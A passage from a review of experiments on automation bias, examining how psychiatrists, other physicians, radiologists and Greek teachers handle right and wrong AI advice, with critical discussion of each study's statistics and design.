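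Participants were much less severe on bad summaries, which averaged 2.95, near the middle of the scale. A wrong dose recommendation contradicts what a psychiatrist knows, but a summary that omits side effects can read perfectly well. Participants gave these ratings even though they had read the full note, which a busy psychiatrist might skip.

The label's influence also varied by question, and was strongest when participants rated how useful a summary was or how confident they would feel using it. It was smaller for accuracy, and not statistically significant for whether the summary had captured the important information. Answering the last two questions involves going back to the note, so comparing a text with its source may weaken the effect of knowing who wrote it. But this result was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for the number of comparisons they made.

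Unlike an AI, "Jane's own psychiatrist" is human and has also met Jane, so some of the preference may have been reasonable trust in someone who knows the patient rather than prejudice against software.

*Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025) reports a related test in which licensed psychologists and psychotherapists rated psychological advice without being told who had written it. They could not tell the AI's advice from the experts', and they preferred the AI's. Yet 93.55% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. It is unclear whether they liked the advice because they thought an expert wrote it, or guessed that an expert wrote it because they liked it. The Canadian researchers avoided this problem by assigning the labels at random.

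Clinicians can follow an AI tool's advice without thinking highly of it, which fits the distinction between trust and reliance. Prescribers in the antidepressant experiment rated wrong advice as less helpful, yet they chose worse drugs after seeing it. Neither experiment suggests that mental health professionals are overly impressed by AI.

### Changing a decision after AI advice

A more direct way to measure influence is to ask clinicians what they would do, show them the advice and ask again. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, a survey of 420 American family doctors and internists, who regularly make decisions about mental health. The physicians read about an invented patient, Jess, and an invented tool, MedAssist. Some had to decide whether to prescribe an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant, and others whether to refer Jess for an assessment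 of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The tool recommended either going ahead or not.

An earlier article by the same team (Ryan et al., 2025) compared the physicians' first inclinations with their final decisions. Of those first inclined not to treat, 66.7% switched when the AI advised treatment. Only about 27% of physicians said the AI had changed their decision.

The gap suggests that people underestimate how much advice influences them, although the two percentages are not strictly comparable. Physicians who were already inclined toward the recommendation had no reason to report a change, and including them would lower the second percentage. Some who switched may also have felt that the AI only settled a decision that was already close.

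The AI's advice may not explain all of the 66.7%, because about 18% of physicians switched even when the AI agreed with them. They presumably changed their minds for other reasons, such as thinking about Jess for longer or answering carelessly the first time. If the same share of the physicians who leaned against treatment would have switched anyway, the AI's advice accounts for roughly 49 of the 67 percentage points, which is still a large effect for a tool they had never used.

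The survey had no reference answer, so it is impossible to tell whether the effect was harmful. A physician who switched from not prescribing to prescribing may have been persuaded to give an unnecessary drug or to treat a depression that would otherwise have been neglected, and both count as one switch. The survey therefore measured influence rather than error, and its 66.7% cannot be used as a rate of automation bias.

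The physicians deciding on a prescription trusted MedAssist a little less than those deciding on a referral and said they relied more on their own examination. Kim and colleagues had treated prescribing as the riskier decision, so the extra caution was sensible, though it amounted to only about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. Giving physicians more information about MedAssist did not change their confidence in their decisions or how effective they thought the tool was.

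Physicians who had used AI before, or knew a lot about it, were more likely to say that MedAssist had contributed to their decision and improved the care they gave. Similarly, prescribers in the antidepressant experiment who were familiar with machine learning found the recommendations more helpful. But they followed the recommendations less, so a questionnaire about how much AI helped would have given the wrong impression of what they did.

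The sample is another reason for caution. The team drew 10,000 names from a national file of physicians and closed the survey when it had 420 responses. Physicians willing to take a 10-to-15-minute survey about AI for a $10 gift card may differ from the other 96% of those sampled.

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students advice from a mock AI system on assessment and triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care and what kind). Participants were more inclined to trust and accept the advice when it matched their own initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were especially sceptical of advice that differed from their judgement.

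Bashkirova and Krpan interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports an existing belief. The bias could protect patients, since a clinician who has reached the right diagnosis will resist a wrong suggestion. It also makes clinicians less likely to accept a correct suggestion when their own diagnosis is wrong.

However, some preference for advice that agrees with one's own view is rational. Suppose a psychiatrist has to decide between depression and bipolar disorder, and she and a tool are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will both be right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%. The shared diagnosis is therefore right about 84% of the time when they agree (49 out of 58), while each is right half the time when they disagree. She should have more confidence in advice that matches her own opinion, so a study needs a reference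 answer to show that she has too much.

Their agreement would mean less if both considered only the patient's current symptoms, since both could then miss an earlier manic episode.

### Trainees and experienced clinicians

Professional experience ought to help people resist bad advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), trainees were right 0% of the time when an autism tool was wrong, but that figure calls for caution because it covers only four decisions.

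The tool, called ADIS, reads a child's clinical notes and marks sentences that appear to describe autistic behaviour as defined in the American diagnostic manual DSM-5. It then suggests whether the child meets the criteria for autism. It uses an older kind of language software that sorts sentences into categories and does not write text. Twenty-one clinicians took part. About half had completed their medical training, and the others included medical students and doctors in paediatric training. Each read notes on four real children, two with the tool and two without, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation.

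Overall, the clinicians were right in 24 of 42 decisions with the tool (57%) and in 28 of 42 without it (67%), a difference that could easily be chance. The preprint also gives the number of decisions behind each percentage, so the count of correct ones follows:

| Decisions made with the tool | Trainees | Clinicians with completed training |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's suggestion was right | 11 of 16 correct (69%) | 9 of 16 correct (56%) |
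| Tool's suggestion was wrong | 0 of 4 correct (0%) | 4 of 6 correct (67%) |

Four wrong decisions out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from zero to about 60%, but they are unlikely to be due to chance alone. Without the tool, trainees were right 65% of the time, and at that rate they would get four decisions in a row wrong only about 1.5% of the time. However, the wrong suggestions concerned just two children, whose notes had led the software to wrong suggestions and may have confused people too.

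Leroy and colleagues report that the effect of a wrong suggestion differed significantly between trainees and trained clinicians (p = 0.031). They seem to have treated all 42 decisions as independent, although each clinician made two, which can make a result look more certain than it is. They also see signs that trained clinicians were too sceptical of correct suggestions. Without the tool, those clinicians were right 68% of the time. At that rate, they would have made about 11 correct decisions out of 16 instead of 9, and a difference of two is too small to establish a habit of excessive doubt.

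In one case, the researchers had meant to remove any diagnosis from the notes but accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. The tool suggested that the child did not have autism. Two of the six clinicians who saw this case with the tool decided correctly, compared with three of the six who saw it without the tool. The tool may have drawn attention away from the sentence, but half of the clinicians without the tool also missed or discounted it.

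The scoring is also open to doubt because it compared participants' referral decisions with an expert's diagnosis. A paediatrician can be right to refer a child who turns out not to be autistic, since the purpose of the evaluation is to find out.

As in the antidepressant experiment, confidence did not indicate accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 2, clinicians' confidence averaged 1.40 when the tool was wrong and 1.31 when it was right. Nineteen of the 21 clinicians thought that most people would learn to use the tool quickly, so its design did not alert them to its errors either. The study is a reason to run a larger one with trainees, but its results can't be used to estimate trainees' error rate.

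In a bigger study, junior psychiatrists improved the most with help from a language model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PsychBench*, asked 60 psychiatrists in China to diagnose patients, consider alternative diagnoses and recommend drugs, both with and without the model's help. Two specialist psychiatrists scored their answers. The 20 junior psychiatrists' average score rose from 22.85 to 26.25 points, about the same as the intermediate group's score without help (26.35). The intermediate and senior groups improved by 1.55 and 1.2 points, but neither change was significant.

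The junior psychiatrists also worked faster, taking about 293 seconds per case instead of 536. Much of their improvement came from more thorough lists of alternative diagnoses, a task in which a model can suggest possibilities people have overlooked. The model barely brought anyone's prescriptions closer to clinical guidelines.

Wang and colleagues did not separate cases the model got right from cases it got wrong. The juniors' higher average could include some cases in which the model misled them, and the four minutes saved per case could come from quicker reading or from less checking. In a separate part of the study, 16 models of that period averaged only about 49% on the patient's main diagnosis, with half marks for naming the right disorder but the wrong subtype. The juniors' results are good evidence that fallible advice can help less experienced clinicians, but they do not show whether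 those clinicians can recognise its errors.

### Suicide risk and current language models

Such experiments are most needed for judgements of suicide risk, but research on these judgements has mostly taken another form. *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models’ recognition of veteran suicide risk* (2025) compares language models with clinicians. It draws on an earlier study in which about 42 social workers, counsellors and psychologists each read four vignettes about American veterans and used a standard table to rate the veterans' immediate and long-term risk.

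This kind of comparison can show whether a model's ratings are closer to the experts' than a typical clinician's are, but not what happens when the clinician sees the model's rating before deciding. Even if a model were more accurate than most clinicians on average, its rating could still lead a good clinician to send home a veteran in danger. The vignettes also show how hard it is to set a reference answer for suicide risk. Experts wrote six of them to fit the table, but after clinicians and researchers rated them, two needed changes before everyone's ratings agreed.

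None of these experiments tested whether mental health professionals catch a current language model's errors. The antidepressant recommendations, Jane Smith's summaries and MedAssist were all simulated, and ADIS only classifies sentences. The model that assisted the Chinese psychiatrists dates from early 2025 at the latest, and much stronger models have been released since. A few clinicians in the autism study chose to use ChatGPT to find evidence in the notes or summarise them, but in too few cases to show its effect.

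van Zyl had to fill the same gap when warning psychologists about automation bias, and took the evidence on language models from a randomised trial with physicians in general medicine. Newer models will probably give wrong advice less often. They also argue for it more fluently than a simulated tool that displays a drug name and two scores, so the older results could overstate or understate how often a psychiatrist would be misled today.

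### Ratings, choices and changes of mind

The four main experiments recorded different things, which explains why they can seem to disagree about whether clinicians trust AI too much.

| Experiment | What clinicians provided | Judgement without the advice | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues | Choice of a drug | Yes, on the same patients in separate cases | Ratings by five experts |
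| Canadian experiment with 83 psychiatrists | Ratings of summaries and recommendations | No | Full notes and treatment guidelines |
| Survey of 420 physicians | Decision to treat or refer | Yes, just before the advice | None |
| Leroy and colleagues | Decision to refer | Yes, from other clinicians on the same children | Expert diagnosis |

Of these measures, quality ratings make clinicians look the most careful, because a psychiatrist who has to score a recommendation is already examining it. People neglect to do this when they are busy. The low ratings for bad advice about Jane Smith's dose show that psychiatrists know enough to reject it, but not that they would do so in the middle of a clinic.

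Clinicians' choices are closer to practice, and comparing them with a reference answer shows how much harm wrong advice does on average. It is harder to tell which clinicians were harmed. A prescriber who picks a poor drug after poor advice may have followed the tool, or she may have been about to make that mistake anyway. Jacobs and colleagues could compare her choice with the one she made unaided for the same patient, but she made that one at another point in a shuffled sequence, and people are not perfectly consistent.

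Recording a first decision just before the advice solves this problem, but clinicians who have committed to an answer may defend it more stubbornly, or consider the case more carefully, than those who see the AI's suggestion at the outset. Most software shows its suggestion at the outset, so the results may not apply to it. Such an experiment also needs a comparison group who reconsider the case without any advice, as shown by the 18% of physicians who switched even though the AI agreed with them.

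An experiment with a first decision, a known right answer and that comparison group would let researchers count how many clinicians abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice and how many kept a wrong one despite right advice. The pathology experiment on tumour cells came close by having experts judge every image alone beforehand. No experiment in the table has all three features. None put clinicians in the position of the nurse whose program gives no warning about a man with an earlier suicide attempt, so the experiments provide considerably better evidence on commission errors than on omission errors.

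## Experiments in general medicine

Few studies have tested how mental health professionals handle a language model's mistakes, so most of the evidence comes from other doctors and nurses. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 studies of clinicians who made decisions with AI help. Only three used a language model, and only one recruited mental health professionals. In general medicine, a blood test or scan can also settle many diagnoses, so researchers can plant a large error in the AI's advice and be sure that it is an error.

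### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences tested whether doctors with AI training would catch such errors. They described the trial in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and later published it in NEJM AI. The 44 participants came from several medical institutions in Pakistan and had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers.

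Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose the patients in six vignettes. They could use ordinary reference material and read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, Bihorac (2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts signals between nerves and muscles. The altered advice suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which is fatal, and cited an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity.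 The case included no electromyogram. A physician could have discovered that by rereading the case, without knowing much about either disease.

Graders who did not know which advice each physician had received scored the answers. According to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), they gave points for plausible diagnoses, findings for or against each one, the top diagnosis and sensible next steps. A physician who wrongly put ALS first could still earn points for listing myasthenia gravis second and ordering the right test.

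Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 8.3 to 19.7. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

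These averages appear to cover all six cases, although both groups had sound advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points came entirely from the other three, where it must have been about 23 points. The effect was presumably larger among physicians who read the flawed advice, since some never opened it.

However, both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the physicians with flawed advice did worse because the errors misled them or because they lacked the good advice that the others received. A similar trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did include a group without AI. Its physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources. If Qazi's physicians would have scored as low on their own, even those with flawed advice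 did better than they would have without AI. The trials may have used different cases, so this is only a possibility, but it is a good reason not to describe the 14 points as the harm done by using ChatGPT.

Unaided performance also varies widely between groups of doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 American physicians. The median score was 74% with conventional resources and 76% with GPT-4 as well, while the model alone scored 92%. These physicians had much less to gain from advice than the Pakistani group, but access to GPT-4 still closed only 2 points of the 18-point gap between them and the model.

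An American study led by Sarah Jabbour in 2023 compared clinicians' accuracy when given wrong AI advice with their accuracy when unaided. The 457 clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure, and systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that accuracy fell to 61.7%, or to 63.9% when the software also explained its prediction, an improvement that could have been due to chance.

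Qazi's trial also had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done worse. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the trial therefore shows that the course did not prevent the effect but does not show that the course was useless. The team has since tested warnings in a second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026).

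### When doctors and software make the same mistake

A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI system may have reached it independently, so researchers need to know how often doctors make that error without seeing the system's diagnosis.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this directly. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by a language model. The researchers deliberately chose 40 difficult cases. In 140 of the 260 consultations, selected at random, the doctor could see an AI assistant that listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, brief reasons and questions to ask. In the other 120, the assistant ran but the doctor could not see its output.

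The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of these (57%). When the suggestion was hidden, it was wrong in 47 consultations, and doctors made the same error in 19 of them (40%), so automation bias can't explain all of the 57%.

| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's | Suggestion visible | Suggestion hidden | Difference |
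|---|---|---|---|
| When the suggestion was wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) | about 16 points |
| When the suggestion was right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) | about 18 points |

The bottom row assumes that the suggestion was right in every consultation where the researchers did not class it as wrong.

Only the difference between the columns can be an effect of the advice. For wrong suggestions, the adjusted difference was 17.0 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8. There may therefore be no effect, or one more than twice as large as the estimate. About 70% of the agreement with wrong suggestions would probably have occurred without the advice.

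One reason for so many shared errors is that the assistant had only the information the doctor collected, so it lacked any symptom the doctor failed to uncover. The random assignment doesn't completely solve this problem, because doctors who could see suggestions may have asked different questions, which could change later suggestions.

Seeing the assistant's view increased doctors' agreement with it by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. The doctors seem to have become more likely to agree with it in general, without getting much better at telling its good suggestions from its bad ones. Their diagnoses still improved overall because the assistant was right more often than not. After adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among a doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

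Agreement is also an imperfect measure of harm, since a doctor who exchanges one wrong diagnosis for another is no less accurate. The published totals allow a rough estimate of how many correct diagnoses were lost. Doctors' first diagnosis was right in 79 consultations with the assistant and 61 without it. After subtracting the diagnoses that matched a correct suggestion, doctors were right in 6 of 51 consultations when they could see a wrong suggestion, and in 14 of 47 when it was hidden from them. This calculation assumes that the graders always counted two correct diagnoses as a match. It rests on small, unadjusted numbers, but it gives more reason for concern than the agreement figures.

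The assistant seemed to help most with hard cases, while accuracy fell by 7.7 points in the easiest quarter of cases. Cusacovich and colleagues rightly treated this pattern as exploratory. They counted a case as hard if the unaided doctors in the same study often got it wrong. A case could therefore count as hard just because those doctors were unlucky with it, and the assistant would then appear to help.

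The unaided doctors could not look anything up, which also favoured the software in the comparison. One of the three authors is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The doctors rated the assistant 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness, although their consultations took about 11% longer.

### Trust after right and wrong advice

Clinicians' trust in a tool may change as they use it repeatedly. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) tracked trust over 21 vignettes in a pilot with 59 nurses and 9 physicians. For each invented patient, participants read a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model, accepted or rejected it, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. They then learned whether the recommendation was right and won or lost ten points.

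The researchers deliberately made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong. They divided the participants equally between two series of cases, each beginning with four correct recommendations followed by two wrong ones. In one series, average trust rose from 5.04 to 5.38 over the first four cases, then fell to 3.56 at the first wrong recommendation. In the other series, it fell to 3.54 at the same point. Participants gave these ratings before they learned the answer, so many of them must have noticed something odd about the recommendation itself.

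Even so, 28 of the 68 participants accepted it. Over the whole experiment, participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (half) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (about 16%). Nurses and physicians can evidently doubt a recommendation and still accept it, although these averages don't show how often the same person did both.

After the early errors, trust continued to decline in one series, ending at 3.21, but showed no overall decline in the other, which ended at 4.32. The researchers could not tell what caused the difference, because the two series used different cases and only the second series had a 45-second limit. People who trusted one recommendation also tended to trust the next. They may have carried over an impression from the previous case, or some people may give higher ratings than others.

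Feedback did not detectably improve people's ability to trust right recommendations more than wrong ones. This is discouraging because the participants learned the correct answer within moments, whereas a psychiatrist may never learn it. But there were only 21 cases, each with different content, so an improvement would have been hard to detect.

Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, but as with the 29 out of 51 in Madrid, nobody recorded what these nurses and physicians would have decided alone. Some may have thought the wrong diagnosis plausible anyway. The time limit adds some uncertainty, because the researchers counted 50 instances with no recorded choice as rejections. Excluding these lowers the rejection rate for right recommendations from 16% to 13%. The participants came from a paid online panel, and the researchers did not verify their professional credentials.

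### Radiologists and wrong advice

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested automation bias by asking 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a standard category that indicates how suspicious it looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed that an AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

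Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that radiologists categorised correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. Jackson and colleagues similarly found that experts did better in two studies of incorrect advice. The mammography experiment again compares wrong advice with right advice, so the drop in accuracy includes the loss of helpful suggestions as well as any harm from misleading ones. The readings also had no consequences for patients.

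Sánchez also describes a small study of omission errors, which the mental health experiments hardly cover. Ten British breast-screening specialists read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the software had failed to mark was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the software. Eye tracking showed that incorrect prompts changed where they looked. The researchers had deliberately included many software errors, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about routine screening. But comparison with the unaided baseline showed that the specialists missed cancers with the software that they would otherwise have found.

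### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite problem. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw a real AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference answers, because many chest diseases have no definitive test.

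The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. Clinical history, which the AI did not use, did improve it. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, but they gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, even though both were based on the same X-ray.

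It may seem odd that someone can give AI too little weight and still be misled by it. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose that half of the patients who have a certain kind of X-ray have a disease. Turn each probability into odds by dividing it by the probability of the opposite, so that 70% becomes 0.7/0.3. A radiologist can combine her view with the AI's as follows:

combined odds = own odds × (AI odds)^w

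Here *w* is the weight she gives the AI. If the two pieces of evidence are independent and both estimates are accurate, *w* should be 1.

Suppose she sees a shadow and thinks the disease is 70% likely, and the AI also gives 70% because of the same shadow. The right answer is still 70%, because the AI's estimate adds no new information. With *w* = 1, she would arrive at about 84%, and even with half that weight (*w* = 0.5) she would arrive at 78%. In another case, she has no idea (50%), while the AI detects a pattern she can't see and correctly gives 95%. With *w* = 0.5, she reaches only 81%. Giving the AI half weight therefore makes her too confident in the first case and too hesitant in the second.

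Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that radiologists who only underweight the AI's predictions would still do better with AI than without it. They can do worse with it if they treat evidence they share with the AI as independent. In the experiment, AI predictions helped when the system was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were already confident. The researchers concluded that, unless people learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

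### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what they asked people to do, how often the advice was wrong and what they used as a comparison.

| Experiment | Task | Wrong advice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi's first trial | Diagnose written cases | 3 of 6 cases, in one group | Physicians with unaltered advice |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Diagnose simulated patients | 98 of 260 consultations | The same software, hidden |
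| Choudhury and colleagues | Accept or reject advice | 11 of 21 cases | Right advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Categorise mammograms | 12 of 40, after ten right | Right advice |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Estimate disease probabilities | The system's own errors | Radiologists without AI |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Agarwal and colleagues measured how people weighed advice across all cases, while the planted-error experiments focused on cases where the advice was wrong. A radiologist can give too little weight to a good system's advice on average and still follow some of its worst mistakes.

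The task probably matters too. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a doctor can easily check its output. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. A radiologist can check the software's output by looking at the spot it marked, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so the doctor may accept it or fall back on her first opinion. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly, though it would explain why Goh's physicians gained so little from a model that outscored them.

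In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. When clinicians see the advice may matter more than its label. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view.

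An AI's confidence is useful only if it matches its accuracy. Agarwal's system came from real data, and its confident predictions improved decisions. But a planted error can sound as confident as good advice, and the invented electromyogram made the ALS diagnosis look better supported than a guess presented as a guess would have. Jackson and colleagues mention a study in which displaying the AI's certainty improved performance overall but reduced it when the displayed certainty was high.

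Planted errors made up 30% to 52% of the advice in the trials that used them, far more than a good clinical tool would get wrong. This exaggerates the total harm but may understate the danger of any single error, since people who have just seen several mistakes have reason to be careful. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how doctors treat a tool that has proved reliable over time, or whether they lose skill after extended use, as a Polish colonoscopy study suggests they might.

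### What applies to psychiatry

The psychiatrist who asks a language model for a painkiller has a task much like that of the doctors in Lahore, because both already have the evidence against a wrong answer. Psychiatrists have no obvious advantage over other doctors in noticing this kind of error. Qazi's result is therefore good evidence that a short course on AI won't protect all of them, though his 14-point figure can't be used as an estimate for psychiatry.

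The findings on diagnosis apply less directly to psychiatry. In the myasthenia case, the vignette included an antibody result that contradicted the advice. No blood test distinguishes depression from bipolar disorder. If an AI wrongly suggests depression, the contradictory evidence may be a manic episode ten years earlier, which the psychiatrist will discover only by asking the patient or a relative or by reading old records. Experiments that include the contradictory evidence in the vignette could therefore make errors look easier to catch than they are in a psychiatric clinic.

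Shared errors may be especially common in psychiatry, because an AI tool that listens to the interview or summarises the psychiatrist's notes relies on the same patient account as the psychiatrist. A psychiatrist who became more confident because such a tool agreed with her would repeat the radiologists' mistake. For example, if a patient remembers a manic episode as a happy and productive spring, talking to his wife would provide better evidence than the tool's agreement.

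Agarwal's finding about clinical history supports overriding a tool when the psychiatrist has information the tool lacks. But the radiologists had useful knowledge of their own and still gave too little weight to a system that was more accurate than most of them.

The percentages from mammography transfer least well, because they depend on image categories, simulated advice and an unusually high error rate. The eye-tracking study suggests what might happen when a suicide-risk program gives no alert. But the radiologists had the missed cancer on their screens, whereas the nurse would have to decide, without any prompt, to request another hospital's records.

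## Experiments with teachers who mark student work

Researchers can test whether teachers catch marking errors by showing them a plainly wrong mark on an exercise with right and wrong answers and seeing whether they change it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) used this method in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* to find out whether teachers correct wrong marks less when they think the marks came from AI.

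### A wrong mark beside the right answers

The participants were 1,339 practising schoolteachers in Greece who answered an online survey. Each saw one exercise in their subject, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek, with five answers and a list of which were correct. The work had supposedly already been marked 5 out of 10, and the survey software randomly attributed this mark to either a colleague or an AI system.

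The mark of 5 was wrong in both versions. In the harsh version, the student had four answers right and deserved 8. In the lenient version, the student had one right and deserved 2. Each teacher saw only one version and then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

Goulas and colleagues measured accuracy with what they call the grading fairness gap:

grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

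A teacher who sees the harsh version and raises the 5 to 6.5 has a gap of |6.5 − 8| = 1.5. If she left the 5 unchanged, her gap would be 3, and if she gave the 8 that the list implied, it would be 0. The measure ignores direction, so a 7 and a 9 both count as a gap of 1.

| Version | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
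| Harsh (work deserved 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Lenient (work deserved 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

### How much the AI label mattered

Teachers left more of a harsh marking error uncorrected when they believed that AI, rather than a colleague, had made it. The paper reports that the remaining gap was 22% larger in the AI group, which it calculates by dividing an adjusted difference of 0.302 by the colleague group's average of 1.386. The unadjusted averages in the paper's text, 1.586 for the AI group and 1.386 for the colleague group, differ by only about 14%. The paper's table gives slightly lower averages.

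The paper also gives a third estimate, 0.264 or about 19%, which it describes as "without controls", although this estimate still adjusts for the teacher's subject and county. The 22% estimate also adjusts for characteristics such as age, education, experience and how generously the teacher had marked an earlier exercise. Such adjustments are legitimate in a randomised experiment and often make an estimate more precise. But 22% is the highest of the three estimates, and its confidence interval runs from about 8% to 36%.

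The label's effect was small, at 0.2 or 0.3 of a point out of ten. Under either label, teachers left much more of the error than that uncorrected. Teachers who thought a colleague had proposed the harsh five still gave marks 1.4 points from the correct one, which they could have worked out by counting correct answers, so nearly half of the three-point error remained. When the five was too lenient, more than 60% of the error remained. Anchoring could explain much of this, but every group saw a five before marking the work. Some teachers may have thought that one answer deserved more credit than another, or have disliked giving anyone 2 out of 10.

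Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article from one of the researchers' universities, says the teachers were less likely to correct a harsh mark from AI. The averages alone don't establish this. If every teacher had either kept the five or changed it to eight, the averages would mean that 53% kept the AI's mark and 46% kept the colleague's. But the same averages could arise if most teachers raised both marks, and raised the AI's slightly less.

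The label made no detectable difference for lenient marks, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues analysed the harsh and lenient versions together and report that the label's effect differed significantly between them. If the two estimates in the table are treated as independent, the difference is about 0.41, with a margin of error of about 0.55 either way, so it could be zero. Their combined analysis may be more precise than this rough calculation, but I would not base a marking policy on this difference until someone has replicated it.

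Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) registered *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* in advance, with two stated aims, to study how teachers perceive human and AI recommendations and why. They did not mention the direction of the error in either aim.

### Low opinions of AI and deference to it

These teachers did not think highly of AI marking. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged 0.03 on whether AI can grade fairly, −1.03 on willingness to let it grade, and −1.33 on whether that would be ethical. Like the Canadian psychiatrists who preferred a colleague's advice, they rated the first marker less favourably when they believed it was an algorithm, but they also corrected its overly harsh marks by less.

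The two findings are compatible if people treat strictness as a sign of competence, which is the explanation Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, gives in the Monash article. A teacher can dislike the idea of AI marking and still think that an AI's low mark reflects a rule she has overlooked.

Goulas and colleagues looked for support in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. After entering their mark, teachers rated the first marker on five qualities, including ability and responsibility. The part of the effect that passes through perceived ability is a product:

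indirect effect = (label's effect on perceived ability) × (perceived ability's association with the gap)

For harsh marks, this came to 0.218, or 73% of the 0.300 total. Perceived responsibility accounted for 0.143, or 47%. The two shares add up to 120% because the qualities overlap heavily, so they can't be separate parts of one effect.

A more serious problem is that the paper's explanation seems to conflict with its own ratings data. The paper proposes that the AI label raised perceived ability, which made teachers accept the harsh mark, but it also reports that teachers rated human markers as more able in both versions. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, the first term in the product is negative, so the product can be positive only if the second term is negative too. Teachers who thought the marker more able would then have corrected the mark more, which is the opposite of the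 proposed explanation. Statistical adjustment might have reversed the difference in perceived ability, but the paper's main text does not reconcile the two statements.

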